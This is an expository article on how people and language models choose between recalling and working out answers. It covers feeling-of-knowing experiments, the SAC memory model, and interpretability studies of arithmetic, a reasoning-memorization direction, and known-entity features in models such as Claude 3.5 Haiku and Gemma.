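Robert Siegler suggested another difficulty. People in these experiments judged problems they had seen within about the past hour, so the problems might still have been active in their minds. After a longer delay, people might have to rely on something else.

In their second experiment, Schunn and colleagues therefore had 25 participants practise 16 problems over 300 trials. The next day, participants saw 16 new problems, mixed with 24 made by swapping the operators in problems they had practised. Sixteen of those 24 were based on problems from the first day and eight on problems from the second. Participants typed their answers, with a limit of 2.5 seconds for retrieval and 30 seconds for calculation.

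Again, swapping the operator in a problem from the same day did not change how often people chose to retrieve the answer. Yet they answered only about 3% of these swapped problems correctly in time, compared with about 36% of the second day's practised problems.

The evidence for an effect after 24 hours is weaker. People chose to retrieve somewhat more often for swapped versions of the problems they had seen most on the previous day, but the difference was not statistically significant. It came close to significance only after Schunn and colleagues removed seven people who had almost always or almost never chosen to retrieve. Their main evidence is a regression in which how often a participant had chosen retrieval for the original problem on the first day predicted the choice for its swapped version on the second (standardized coefficient 0.75). How often the participant had actually retrieved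 the original answer did not improve the prediction (−0.02).

That contrast again favours familiarity over an early read. However, the regression appears to pool all 25 participants, and some people choose to retrieve more readily than others, whatever the problem. They would do so on both days, which would produce part of the correlation even if nobody remembered the problems overnight.

### Five equations for a feeling of knowing

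Schunn and colleagues turned the familiarity account into a computer model called SAC, for "source of activation confusion". It represents memory as a network of nodes. The numbers 23 and 27, the operators × and #, and every problem the person has seen each have a node. Links connect the numbers and operators to the problems, and the problems to their answers. Each node has an activation, a value that rises when the person sees or thinks of the item it represents.

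A node has a base level of activation, *B*, which depends on how often and how recently the person has encountered the item:

*B* = *c* Σ *t*ᵢ⁻ᵈ

Here *t*ᵢ is the time since the *i*-th encounter, counted in trials, and Σ sums the terms for all encounters. The constants are *c* = 5 and *d* = 0.175. If a person saw a problem 1, 10 and 100 trials ago, the three encounters contribute about 5.0, 3.3 and 2.2, so *B* is about 10.6. Schunn and colleagues treated a 24-hour delay as 4,800 trials, which would reduce the problem's familiarity, *B*, to about 3.4.

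Seeing an item also raises its current activation, *A*, above the base level for a short time. After each trial, *A* changes by

Δ*A* = −*p*(*A* − *B*)

With *p* = 0.8, a node loses 80% of its activation above the base level on every trial. A node with a base level of 20 and a current activation of 60 drops to 28 after one trial and is almost back at 20 after three.

Links also get stronger with use and weaker with time. The strength *S* of a link depends on the times since the two items last occurred together:

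*S* = Σ *t*ᵢ^(−*d*_L)

The constant *d*_L is 0.12, so links fade more slowly than nodes.

When the person reads a problem, the nodes for its parts become active and pass activation on. A problem node *r* receives

Δ*A*ᵣ = Σₛ *A*ₛ × (*S*ₛᵣ / Σᵢ *S*ₛᵢ)

where *s* stands for each number or operator in the problem. The fraction is the share of that item's total link strength that leads to problem *r*. An operator such as × has links to many problems, so it passes little activation to any one of them.

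Finally, the activation of the most active problem node determines the probability of choosing to retrieve:

*P* = *N*[(*A* − *T*)/σ]

*T* is a threshold that differs from person to person, and σ is 45. *N* gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of its argument, so *P* is 0.5 when the activation equals *T*. Unlike the confidence criterion, *T* applies to the question, so a person can compare the question's activation with *T* before any answer comes to mind.

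For example, if a person with *T* = 100 has seen 23 × 27 a little over twenty times, the problem's base level is 50. Reading the problem raises the nodes for 23, 27 and × to 50 each, the value that Schunn and colleagues used. If nine-tenths of the link strength from each number and a tenth of that from the operator lead to 23 × 27, each number adds 45 and the operator adds 5. The problem's activation is then 50 + 45 + 45 + 5 = 145, which is one σ above the threshold, so *P* = *N*(1) = 0.84. A less familiar problem with an activation of 55 is one σ below the threshold, so *P* is 0.16.

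Now the same person sees 23 # 27 for the first time. The network has no node for this problem, so the most active node is still the one for 23 × 27. That node loses the 5 units of activation from the × sign but keeps the other 140, so the probability of choosing to retrieve drops only from 0.84 to 0.81. Neither the answer to the new problem, 120, nor the answer to the old one, 621, affects the calculation. For the same reason, a problem that someone has seen 28 times gets the same activation whether they answered it eight times or every time.

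SAC also gives a reason for judging first. Estimating whether memory holds an answer would have little point if it took as much work as retrieving it. But in the network, activation passes through the problem node on its way to the answer, so the feeling of knowing is available at that point without extra work, and a person can go directly to calculation if the problem is unfamiliar. As the problem became familiar, a search of memory would seem more and more worthwhile, which would fit Bajic and Rickard's finding that people paused longer before counting as they came closer to their first recall.

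The model matched people's choices well, accounting for 85% of the variation in Reder and Ritter's data. With the same constants but new thresholds for the new participants, it accounted for 69% in Schunn and colleagues' first experiment and 49% for the rarely answered problems alone. Much of this fit comes from giving each person a separate threshold, however. When Schunn and colleagues shuffled the model's predictions for Reder and Ritter's trials within each participant, the predictions still accounted for 54%. A simple model in which people choose to retrieve increasingly often as the session goes on accounted for 71%, though it can't explain why people would choose to retrieve more often on swapped problems with familiar numbers than on others.

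SAC also needed an exception for eight of the 58 people whose choices it simulated. They almost never chose to retrieve for one of the two operators, however familiar the problem, perhaps because some of them saw no point in memorizing the answers to an invented operation. Schunn and colleagues simulated these people with a "never retrieve" rule.

### When possible answers come to mind

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, explains the feeling of knowing differently in *How do we know that we know?* (1993). He argues that the feeling depends on the attempt to retrieve an answer. Someone trying to remember a name may recall its first letter, its length or a similar name. The more of these fragments come to mind, and the more easily they do, the stronger the feeling. Koriat calls this amount and ease of recall "accessibility". People can't tell directly whether the fragments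 are right, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

In one of his experiments, people studied strings of letters, tried to recall them and then judged whether they would recognize the correct string. Their confidence rose with the number of letters they had recalled, including incorrect ones. Their confidence was still a useful guide to whether they would recognize the string, because letters that come to mind are more often right than wrong. The gamma correlation with later recognition was 0.55 for people's judgments and 0.58 for the number of letters they had recalled.

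Some questions bring mostly wrong answers to mind. When Koriat asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in, none of them knew, but 42% gave an answer, naming nine different states. Those who gave no answer still put their chance of recognizing the right state at 45%, when it was actually 8%. The same question about the College of William and Mary produced no answers and little feeling of knowing.

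Earlier experiments had mostly supported familiarity. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe had people learn pairs of words and later judge whether they would recognize the second word when they could not recall it. Seeing the first word in an earlier task strengthened this feeling of knowing without improving recall, while having generated the second word themselves improved only recall. But in a further experiment with general-knowledge questions, seeing the answer beforehand also strengthened the feeling. People made these judgments after recall had failed, so the results provide little evidence about how people initially choose a strategy.

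In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) varied both how familiar a question's subject was and how many possible answers could come to mind. They wrote questions in sets of four. For example, one set covered *Swan Lake* and a little-known ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*, with questions about who composed the music for each and who choreographed it. *Swan Lake* is the more familiar title, and people can think of more composers than choreographers. Forty students tried to answer questions of this kind and then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. The estimates averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. They were also higher when many possible answers could come to mind, but mostly for familiar subjects.

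Koriat and Levy-Sadot conclude that the two accounts describe different stages. Familiarity with the question comes first and determines whether the person searches memory. If they do, whatever they find can strengthen their feeling that they know the answer. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) had suggested, from a study of words on the tip of the tongue, that people look briefly at a question before they try to retrieve the answer.

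If that is right, the number of possible answers should matter little when people have to judge at once. Koriat and Levy-Sadot tested this by having 60 students decide whether to bet that they would later choose correctly between two answers. Half decided as soon as they had read the question, and the rest waited ten seconds. Those who decided at once bet on 60% of the questions about familiar subjects and 22% of those about unfamiliar ones. But they also bet more often when a question had many possible answers (48%) than when it had few (35%). The effect was smaller but still present (55% against 48%) among twenty other students, who were under more pressure to be quick and took 1.7 seconds on average.

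So even a fast feeling of knowing depends on more than familiarity, at least for general-knowledge questions. Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggest that reading a question brings vague associations to mind before any deliberate search. This doesn't overturn Reder's account of arithmetic, because her participants had half as much time and a two-digit multiplication brings few possible answers to mind unless the person has practised it. In both sets of experiments, familiarity had the larger or more reliable effect.

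The bets also show that familiarity can mislead. Koriat and Levy-Sadot deliberately used very hard questions, and the students later picked the right one of two answers less than half the time. They were not significantly more accurate on the familiar subjects, which had attracted many more bets. On more ordinary questions, the feeling of knowing is usually informative. Koriat notes that its predictions are typically better than chance, "though far from perfect".

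### Recording the brain during the choice

If people judge familiarity before they retrieve an answer, their brains should show an early sign of it. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated Reder and Ritter's task while recording electrical activity from participants' scalps. This activity changes within milliseconds of an event in the brain, but it shows only roughly where in the brain it comes from. Averaging the recordings over many trials brings out the response to the problem appearing on the screen.

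The main comparison used problems that participants had already seen 11 to 20 times. It compared trials on which they chose to retrieve and then gave the right answer in time with trials on which they chose to calculate. Across the 19 participants analysed, the recordings differed within about 200 milliseconds of the problem appearing. The voltage was higher before successful retrievals, first at the front and centre of the scalp between 180 and 280 milliseconds, and then over a wider area between 300 and 550 milliseconds. Both the early and late responses also grew as problems became more familiar.

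These differences appeared well before people could have given an answer. Earlier recordings from other memory tasks had linked familiarity to activity between 300 and 500 milliseconds, and the recollection of details to activity between 400 and 800 milliseconds, so Paynter and colleagues did not expect a difference as early as 200 milliseconds. They suggest that the early response reflects how easily the person takes in the problem and the later one corresponds to the activation of the problem node in SAC.

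Some participants never gave a correct answer from memory in time. The paper gives their number as nine in one place and seven in another. Their brain responses grew little or not at all as problems became familiar. Schunn and colleagues would have given such people the "never retrieve" rule. Paynter and colleagues think it more likely that these people never got the signal that would have prompted them to search their memory.

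The signal is harder to interpret because, when people chose to retrieve but failed, their recordings did not differ significantly from those before a calculation. If the signal drives the choice, it should appear before every attempt to retrieve, including failed ones. Paynter and colleagues conclude that the signal was a better predictor than people's own choices of whether they could retrieve the answer. But a signal that reflects knowledge of the answer, not familiarity with the problem, would also predict this. The failed attempts do not settle which of the two it reflects, because they came from less familiar problems and there were only about five per participant. The recordings show that the brain distinguishes the two kinds of trial very early, but not that this difference causes the choice.

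### Past success and advice

People can choose differently on the same question in different circumstances. In *Bringing Together the Psychometric and Strategy Worlds*, Reder and Schunn distinguish cues in the question, such as familiar words, from cues in the situation, such as how well a strategy has been working.

In Reder's experiments, people read a short story and then judged whether various statements were plausible in light of it. They could search their memory for the statement or infer from the rest of the story whether it was likely to be true. In 1987, Reder varied how often the story had explicitly included the statement or its exact contradiction, since searching memory works only in those cases. People searched memory more in the parts of the experiment where this worked more often. According to Paynter and colleagues, they were unaware that the success rates had changed or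 that they were using more than one strategy. Telling people which strategy was more likely to work also shifted their choices.

In a 1988 experiment, Reder mixed questions about a story people had just read with questions about one they had read two days earlier. People could not know which story a question would be about until they saw it. They still tended to search memory to answer questions about the recent story and to rely on inference for the older one, so a quick look at the question must have been enough to change their strategy.

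The version of SAC that Schunn and colleagues tested covers only cues in the question. They left cues in the situation to future work. One simple way to add situational cues would be to let success or advice change the threshold, *T*. For a problem with an activation of 100, lowering *T* from 100 to 55 would raise the probability of choosing to retrieve from 0.50 to 0.84, even though the problem would be no more familiar.

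People also differ in how readily they adjust to changing circumstances. Reder and Schunn had participants land planes in a simulated air traffic control task and varied the share of planes that needed the long runway. Keeping that runway free makes sense only when many planes need it. Most of the 57 participants in the main group adjusted their use of the runways, some much more than others. Those who adjusted more tended to be better at inductive reasoning (working out a rule from examples). Working memory and processing speed did not predict who would adjust.

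## Recall and calculation inside a language model

Psychologists can often tell whether a person is remembering or calculating by how long the answer takes. This doesn't work for a model that answers immediately, because every pass runs through the same layers whatever the question. Researchers have to examine the model's hidden states and weights to find out whether it has two separate routes to an answer.

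Most of this evidence comes from small models with public weights, typically between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters. The main exceptions are a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published.

### How a model recalls a fact

An MLP layer contains thousands of units called neurons, and each works a little like an entry in an index. A neuron has a key, a list of numbers that the layer compares with the hidden state. The better the match, the higher the neuron's activation, *a*. It also has a value, *v*, a second list of numbers that the layer adds to the hidden state in proportion to the activation. The output of a layer with *n* neurons is the sum of these contributions:

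output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as key-value memories. They found that keys respond to particular topics or short word sequences, and that values can raise the scores of plausible next tokens. For instance, a neuron that responds to text about the Eiffel Tower might raise the score of "Paris".

To answer a factual question, a model usually has to combine the subject with the attribute requested. In 2023, Geva and other colleagues described how two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, do this for phrases such as "The capital of France is". Early MLP layers add many facts about France to the hidden state at the token "France". Attention layers carry to the last position the information that the requested attribute is a capital. Later attention layers then pick out the matching fact, Paris, and copy it to the last position, where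 the model produces the next token.

Anthropic researchers found a similar division when they studied the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the activity that represents Dallas, the activity for Texas also dropped, but the activity that prepares the model to name a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the activity for "capital" instead, the preparation to name a capital weakened and the activity for Texas hardly changed. The model recalls a fact at each step, and its reasoning consists of using the first fact to find the second.

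### A bag of heuristics

If models have a separate route for calculation, it should show up in arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) looked for one in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare problems such as 226 − 68, in which both numbers and the answer are single tokens, and analysed only those the model solved correctly.

To find which components of the model matter, researchers ran it on 226 − 68 but replaced one component's output with its output for a different problem, such as 21 + 17. A component was important if the replacement made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads (units within the attention layers) copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer there.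 A probe could read the answer reliably only at that position and from layer 16 onwards.

About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers. Many of them respond to simple numerical patterns. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. The approximate sizes of the two numbers are enough for it to do this. Other neurons respond to certain digits, to numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number, or to two identical numbers.

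A simplified example shows how such neurons can produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, a second to every answer that ends in 8, and a third to every answer whose middle digit is 5. Only 158 gets all three points, although none of the neurons stores 158 as the answer to 226 − 68.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern. The test was fairly lenient, since it required only about 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron most and the problems that fit the pattern. But the model can't have a separate neuron for each problem, because there are about half a million subtractions with numbers up to 1,000 and no negative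 answers.

This method falls between recall and ordinary calculation. The model has stored the rules but not the answer, and it applies many of the rules at the same time, whereas a person would work through steps in order.

The same neurons also seem to handle calculations written in other forms. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked the neurons by importance separately for each format. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer.

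Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model had solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model uses the same neurons for every format and fails when their activations are wrong. However, the copied activations came from late layers, so they may already have contained the correct answer and transferred it to the failed attempt. The original mistake could have occurred in earlier layers, where the model processes the problem.

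### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths, one for a rough estimate and one for the last digit, which shows how such rules can fit together. To trace these paths, Anthropic's researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's MLP layers. This network's units, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 9". The researchers plotted the activity of features across all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 to see what each one responds to.

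For the estimate, a feature for adding a number near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. This second feature supports answers near 92.

At the same time, features that detect a final 6 and a final 9 feed into a lookup feature for 6 + 9, which supports answers ending in 5.

The estimate and the last digit together determine the answer, though neither is enough alone. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a sum between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 must be 95. The estimate therefore needs to be accurate only to within about five, and the model never has to carry the 1. If the estimate were worse but the last digit were right, the answer would be wrong by a multiple of ten. The model might answer 85 or 105, for example.

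In Logan's theory of human skill, memory and calculation run at the same time, and whichever finishes first supplies the whole answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, a stored one-digit sum and a rough estimate each supply part of the answer in the same pass.

The readable network is only an approximation, and it reproduces the outputs of the MLP layers with an error of about 22%. Other researchers describe addition differently. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that models combine features that track the approximate size of the answer with features that repeat at regular intervals, such as those that distinguish odd from even numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of helix, and proposed that the models add using a "Clock"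 algorithm.

The ten digits can be placed on a circle, 36 degrees apart, with 6 at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. Adding these two angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. This is the last digit of 15, and looking up 6 + 9 in a table would give the same digit. Whether the last digit counts as remembered or calculated may therefore depend partly on how researchers describe the model's activity.

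### Addition without a sum

The lookup feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no sum. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year, 1995, in a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model has information about when the journal began, and in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the founding year. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

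The feature is also active in a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurements in the table lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the current one started at minute 6, so the model predicts that it ended at minute 45.

The model produced a journal article's publication year by combining stored information about the journal with addition, although most people would call the year a fact to recall. The addition itself used a lookup feature.

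Features of this kind can also supply an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to answer 9, but they also pass the 9 to features that use it in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour using the 9 in the multiplication over giving it as the answer, and the model answers 27.

*A geometric calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, describes another hidden addition. To find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one pass.

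A model can also learn a procedure without having stored all the results it needs to carry it out. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a model with only 86 million parameters on 90,000 arithmetic problems with written steps in Indonesian. Early in training, the model followed the right procedure but often got the small sums and products within it wrong. As it made fewer of these mistakes, its accuracy rose from under 10% to about 60%. It eventually solved more than 80% of problems not in its training data.

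Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this development to people learning mental arithmetic. The comparison fits only loosely with the children in Siegler's studies, who could fall back on repeated addition. This model's written procedure did not break single-digit products into smaller steps, so the model had no slower method for finding those products before it had learned them.

The question of whether a model recalled or calculated an answer may therefore have no single correct reply. It makes more sense to ask about each part of the answer separately. For 36 + 59, those parts could be the last digit and the estimate of the total.

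### One direction for reasoning

Even if most answers mix recall and reasoning, a model could have a general setting that favours one or the other. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that it does in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The direction in the title is a list of numbers, the same length as the hidden state, that researchers can add to the hidden state or measure within it.

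To find the direction, they compared questions that call for reasoning with questions that call for memory. The reasoning questions included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its multilingual version, MGSM. The memory questions included PopQA, which asks for facts, and the humanities sections of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each question in MMLU-Pro, another set of exam questions, from 0 for memory to 1 for reasoning. They put questions that scored above 0.5 in the reasoning group and the rest in the memory group.

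For each layer, the direction *r* is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups:

*r* = (1/*N*_R) Σ *h*(*x*) − (1/*N*_M) Σ *h*(*x*)

The first sum covers the *N*_R reasoning questions and the second covers the *N*_M memory questions. *h*(*x*) is the hidden state at the last token of question *x*, just before the model begins to answer. For example, if each hidden state had only two numbers, a reasoning average of (3, 1) and a memory average of (1, 2) would give *r* = (2, −1).

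To place a question along this direction, researchers multiply each number in its hidden state by the matching number in *r*, add the products and divide by the length of *r*. If *r* is (2, −1), a hidden state of (2, 1) gives (4 − 1)/√5, or about 1.34. A higher result means the question lies further towards the reasoning side.

Hong and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, each with and without training to follow instructions. Reasoning questions mostly fell on one side and memory questions on the other, especially in the middle layers. The position of an MMLU-Pro question also matched GPT-4o's score well, with a rank correlation of 0.840 for Llama and 0.752 for Mistral. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

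They then tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. During each pass, they replaced the hidden state *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*r*

A positive α pushes the model towards reasoning and a negative α pushes it towards memory. The researchers chose the size of α using separate questions. On each test set, they then pushed the model towards the side they had assigned that set to. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this change.

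| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

The direction clearly influences the answers, but the large accuracy gains are nearly all on MMLU-Pro. On GSM8K and PopQA, the gains were only 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

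In one example, Llama 3 8B was asked how fast a sound wave travels when its frequency quadruples, and it reasoned its way to a quarter of the original speed. After a push towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed of sound in air does not depend on frequency. This question was among 184 that Llama had answered wrongly and whose position disagreed with GPT-4o's label. Pushing these questions to the other side corrected 21% of the answers. But all the answers were wrong to begin with, so accuracy could not fall, and even random changes might have corrected some of them.

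Comparing GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic is more informative. GSM-Symbolic takes 100 problems from GSM8K and creates 50 versions of each, with changes such as different numbers, so memorized answers would help only with the originals. When Hong and colleagues pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy dropped more on the new versions than on the originals. A small push slightly improved accuracy on the originals.

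This is their best evidence that the direction affects how a model answers, because both sets contain the same kind of question. But if the new versions were harder for the models, almost any disturbance might have done more damage there. Pushing equally hard in a random direction would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Separating questions by vocabulary

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested the idea of a reasoning direction on Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth the size of the models that Hong and colleagues used. In an initial comparison between mathematics problems and factual questions, a question's length alone predicted its type with about 96.5% accuracy. Nabi therefore assembled 400 questions, half mathematical and half factual, with similar ranges of length, which reduced the accuracy of predictions from length alone to 65%.

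The same difference-in-means formula, applied to the best layer, separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy, misclassifying one of the 400 questions. A probe that could weight each of the 1,024 numbers in the hidden state separately did no better. But a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 96%, so the separation in the hidden states could largely reflect vocabulary or subject.

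Hong and colleagues point out that their direction works across languages, subjects and question formats, so it probably doesn't depend on particular words. It could still reflect a difference in subject matter, because a mathematics problem is about quantities in both Chinese and English.

Even a perfect separation would not show how the model produced its answers, because the labels describe the questions, and a model can answer the same question in different ways. For example, a model that has memorized a GSM8K problem with its solution only has to recall the answer. GPT-4o would still label the problem as reasoning because it looks like mathematics, and the model's hidden state could well fall on the reasoning side.

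A better test would keep the question the same and change the method. For example, researchers could train one copy of a model on 47 × 86 = 4,042 until it memorized the answer, while another copy still had to work it out. If the two copies differed along the direction when they answered 47 × 86, and differed much less on problems that neither had memorized, the direction would be more likely to reflect the method. Reder and Ritter dealt with a similar difficulty in people by varying exposure to the parts of a problem separately from exposure to the whole problem.

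Further training can also change the direction. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly available version that had been trained further on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged 0.453 over the layers. That corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. Directions taken from trained probes gave a similar average, 0.445.

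The old and new directions are still related, since their cosine is further from zero than the few hundredths that would be usual for two random directions in 1,024 dimensions. A newly calculated direction also separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the model had kept the information but represented it differently.

This matters for methods that calculate a direction once and keep using it, such as DiRL, a 2026 training method that calculates one before reinforcement learning and then keeps it fixed. Nabi did not test whether using a fixed direction makes DiRL less effective. The study covers only one trained version of one small model, which other people had trained, so it can't show when or why the direction moved.

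### Disabling parts of the model

If recall and reasoning depend on different parts of a model, disabling one part should impair one ability and leave the other largely intact. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. Disabling the components they had linked to recall reduced accuracy by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the components linked to reasoning reduced accuracy by 3% on recall questions and 14% on reasoning questions. Disabling the same number of random components reduced accuracy by 2% on both.

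This is weak evidence, because the study used only 30 questions of each kind. The summary mentions three families of models, but the description of the experiments names only Qwen2.5-7B. The text also places recall mostly in early layers and reasoning in late ones, but a table lists the layers specialized for reasoning as 1, 2 and 18.

Another problem is that a model could answer at least one of the reasoning questions from memory. That question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in.

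Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They removed parts of the weights of OLMo 2 7B using a method that does not require knowing which abilities each part supports. The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights change slightly in a particular direction.

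Some weights matter for many kinds of text. Changing them raises the error on all of that text, so their average curvature is high. Weights that help reproduce one memorized passage may matter a lot for that passage but hardly at all for other text, so their average curvature is low. Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens of training text.

The calculation splits each weight matrix into many components, each of which reads one pattern from the layer's input and writes another to its output. A component's estimated curvature is λ × μ, where μ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in typical text and λ measures how sensitive the prediction error is to the output pattern. In three late layers, the researchers kept the components with the highest products, taken in descending order until they made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest. For example,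 if the λ values were 3 and 1 and the μ values were 4 and 1, the four products would be 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Only the first component would remain, because 12 is 60% of 20.

Before this change, the model could complete 99.9% of a chosen set of memorized passages word for word, and afterwards only 3.4%. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
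|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reproducing memorized text | 3–16% |

Factual recall suffered more than answering from a supplied text, as we would expect if the model had lost some stored knowledge. But arithmetic suffered even more, while logical reasoning was almost unaffected.

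A word problem about sheep shows how specific the damage could be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The altered model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, but it then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

The model may have memorized many arithmetic problems, or precise arithmetic may depend on weights that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found fit the second, because a neuron that supports only answers between 150 and 180 would be of little use for most text.

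The evidence that logic improved is less convincing. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the altered model correctly evaluates "False or not (True) and False" as False, while the original model answers True. But the altered model makes a mistake in its working, where it evaluates "False or not (True)" as True.

Some facts were also more vulnerable than others. The model's accuracy on countries' largest cities, which training text mentions often, barely changed, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives dropped by 78%. The method therefore seems to separate weights used for many purposes from weights used for few, and both recall and calculation can depend on either kind.

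## The signals that tell a model whether it knows the answer

People often decide whether to search their memory based on how familiar a question looks, before any answer comes to mind. Researchers have found activity inside language models that could play a similar role. This activity distinguishes names a model recognizes from names it doesn't, and changing it can make the model answer a question or decline to. Most of this research uses factual questions that the model can't work out, so it can only answer or say that it doesn't know.

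### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Anthropic's researchers examined this choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the method that had revealed the two paths for adding 36 and 59. They gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. The model apologized and replied that it could not find a record of a sports figure by that name.

Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat format, the same model guessed "Pickleball". In training text, a sentence that begins this way is likely to end with a sport, so naming one is a reasonable prediction. Developers later train models not to guess like this when they reply as an assistant.

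In the chat version, sports features still push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it towards an apology. Features that respond to almost any chat conversation activate the "can't answer" group, so the model declines by default. "Unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, strengthen the push towards an apology. Nothing about Michael Batkin turns either group off, so the model apologizes.

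When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, and in some cases chess. When they weakened those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical". Contrary to the explanation, strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

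The circuit also suggests why models sometimes make things up. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Asked for one by Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name any. Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they were inactive for Batson. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer about Karpathy, and activating them made it invent an answer about Batson.

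The model answered a question about Karpathy even though only his name, and not the fact requested, was familiar to it. People similarly chose to retrieve the answer to 23 # 27 because they had practised 23 × 27.

### Known names in Gemma

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2, a family of Google models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

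They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature received a score:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that responds to 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find a feature that works for all kinds of names, Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They found an unknown-name feature the same way, but subtracted the response rate for known names from the rate for unknown ones. The best features were in the middle layers.

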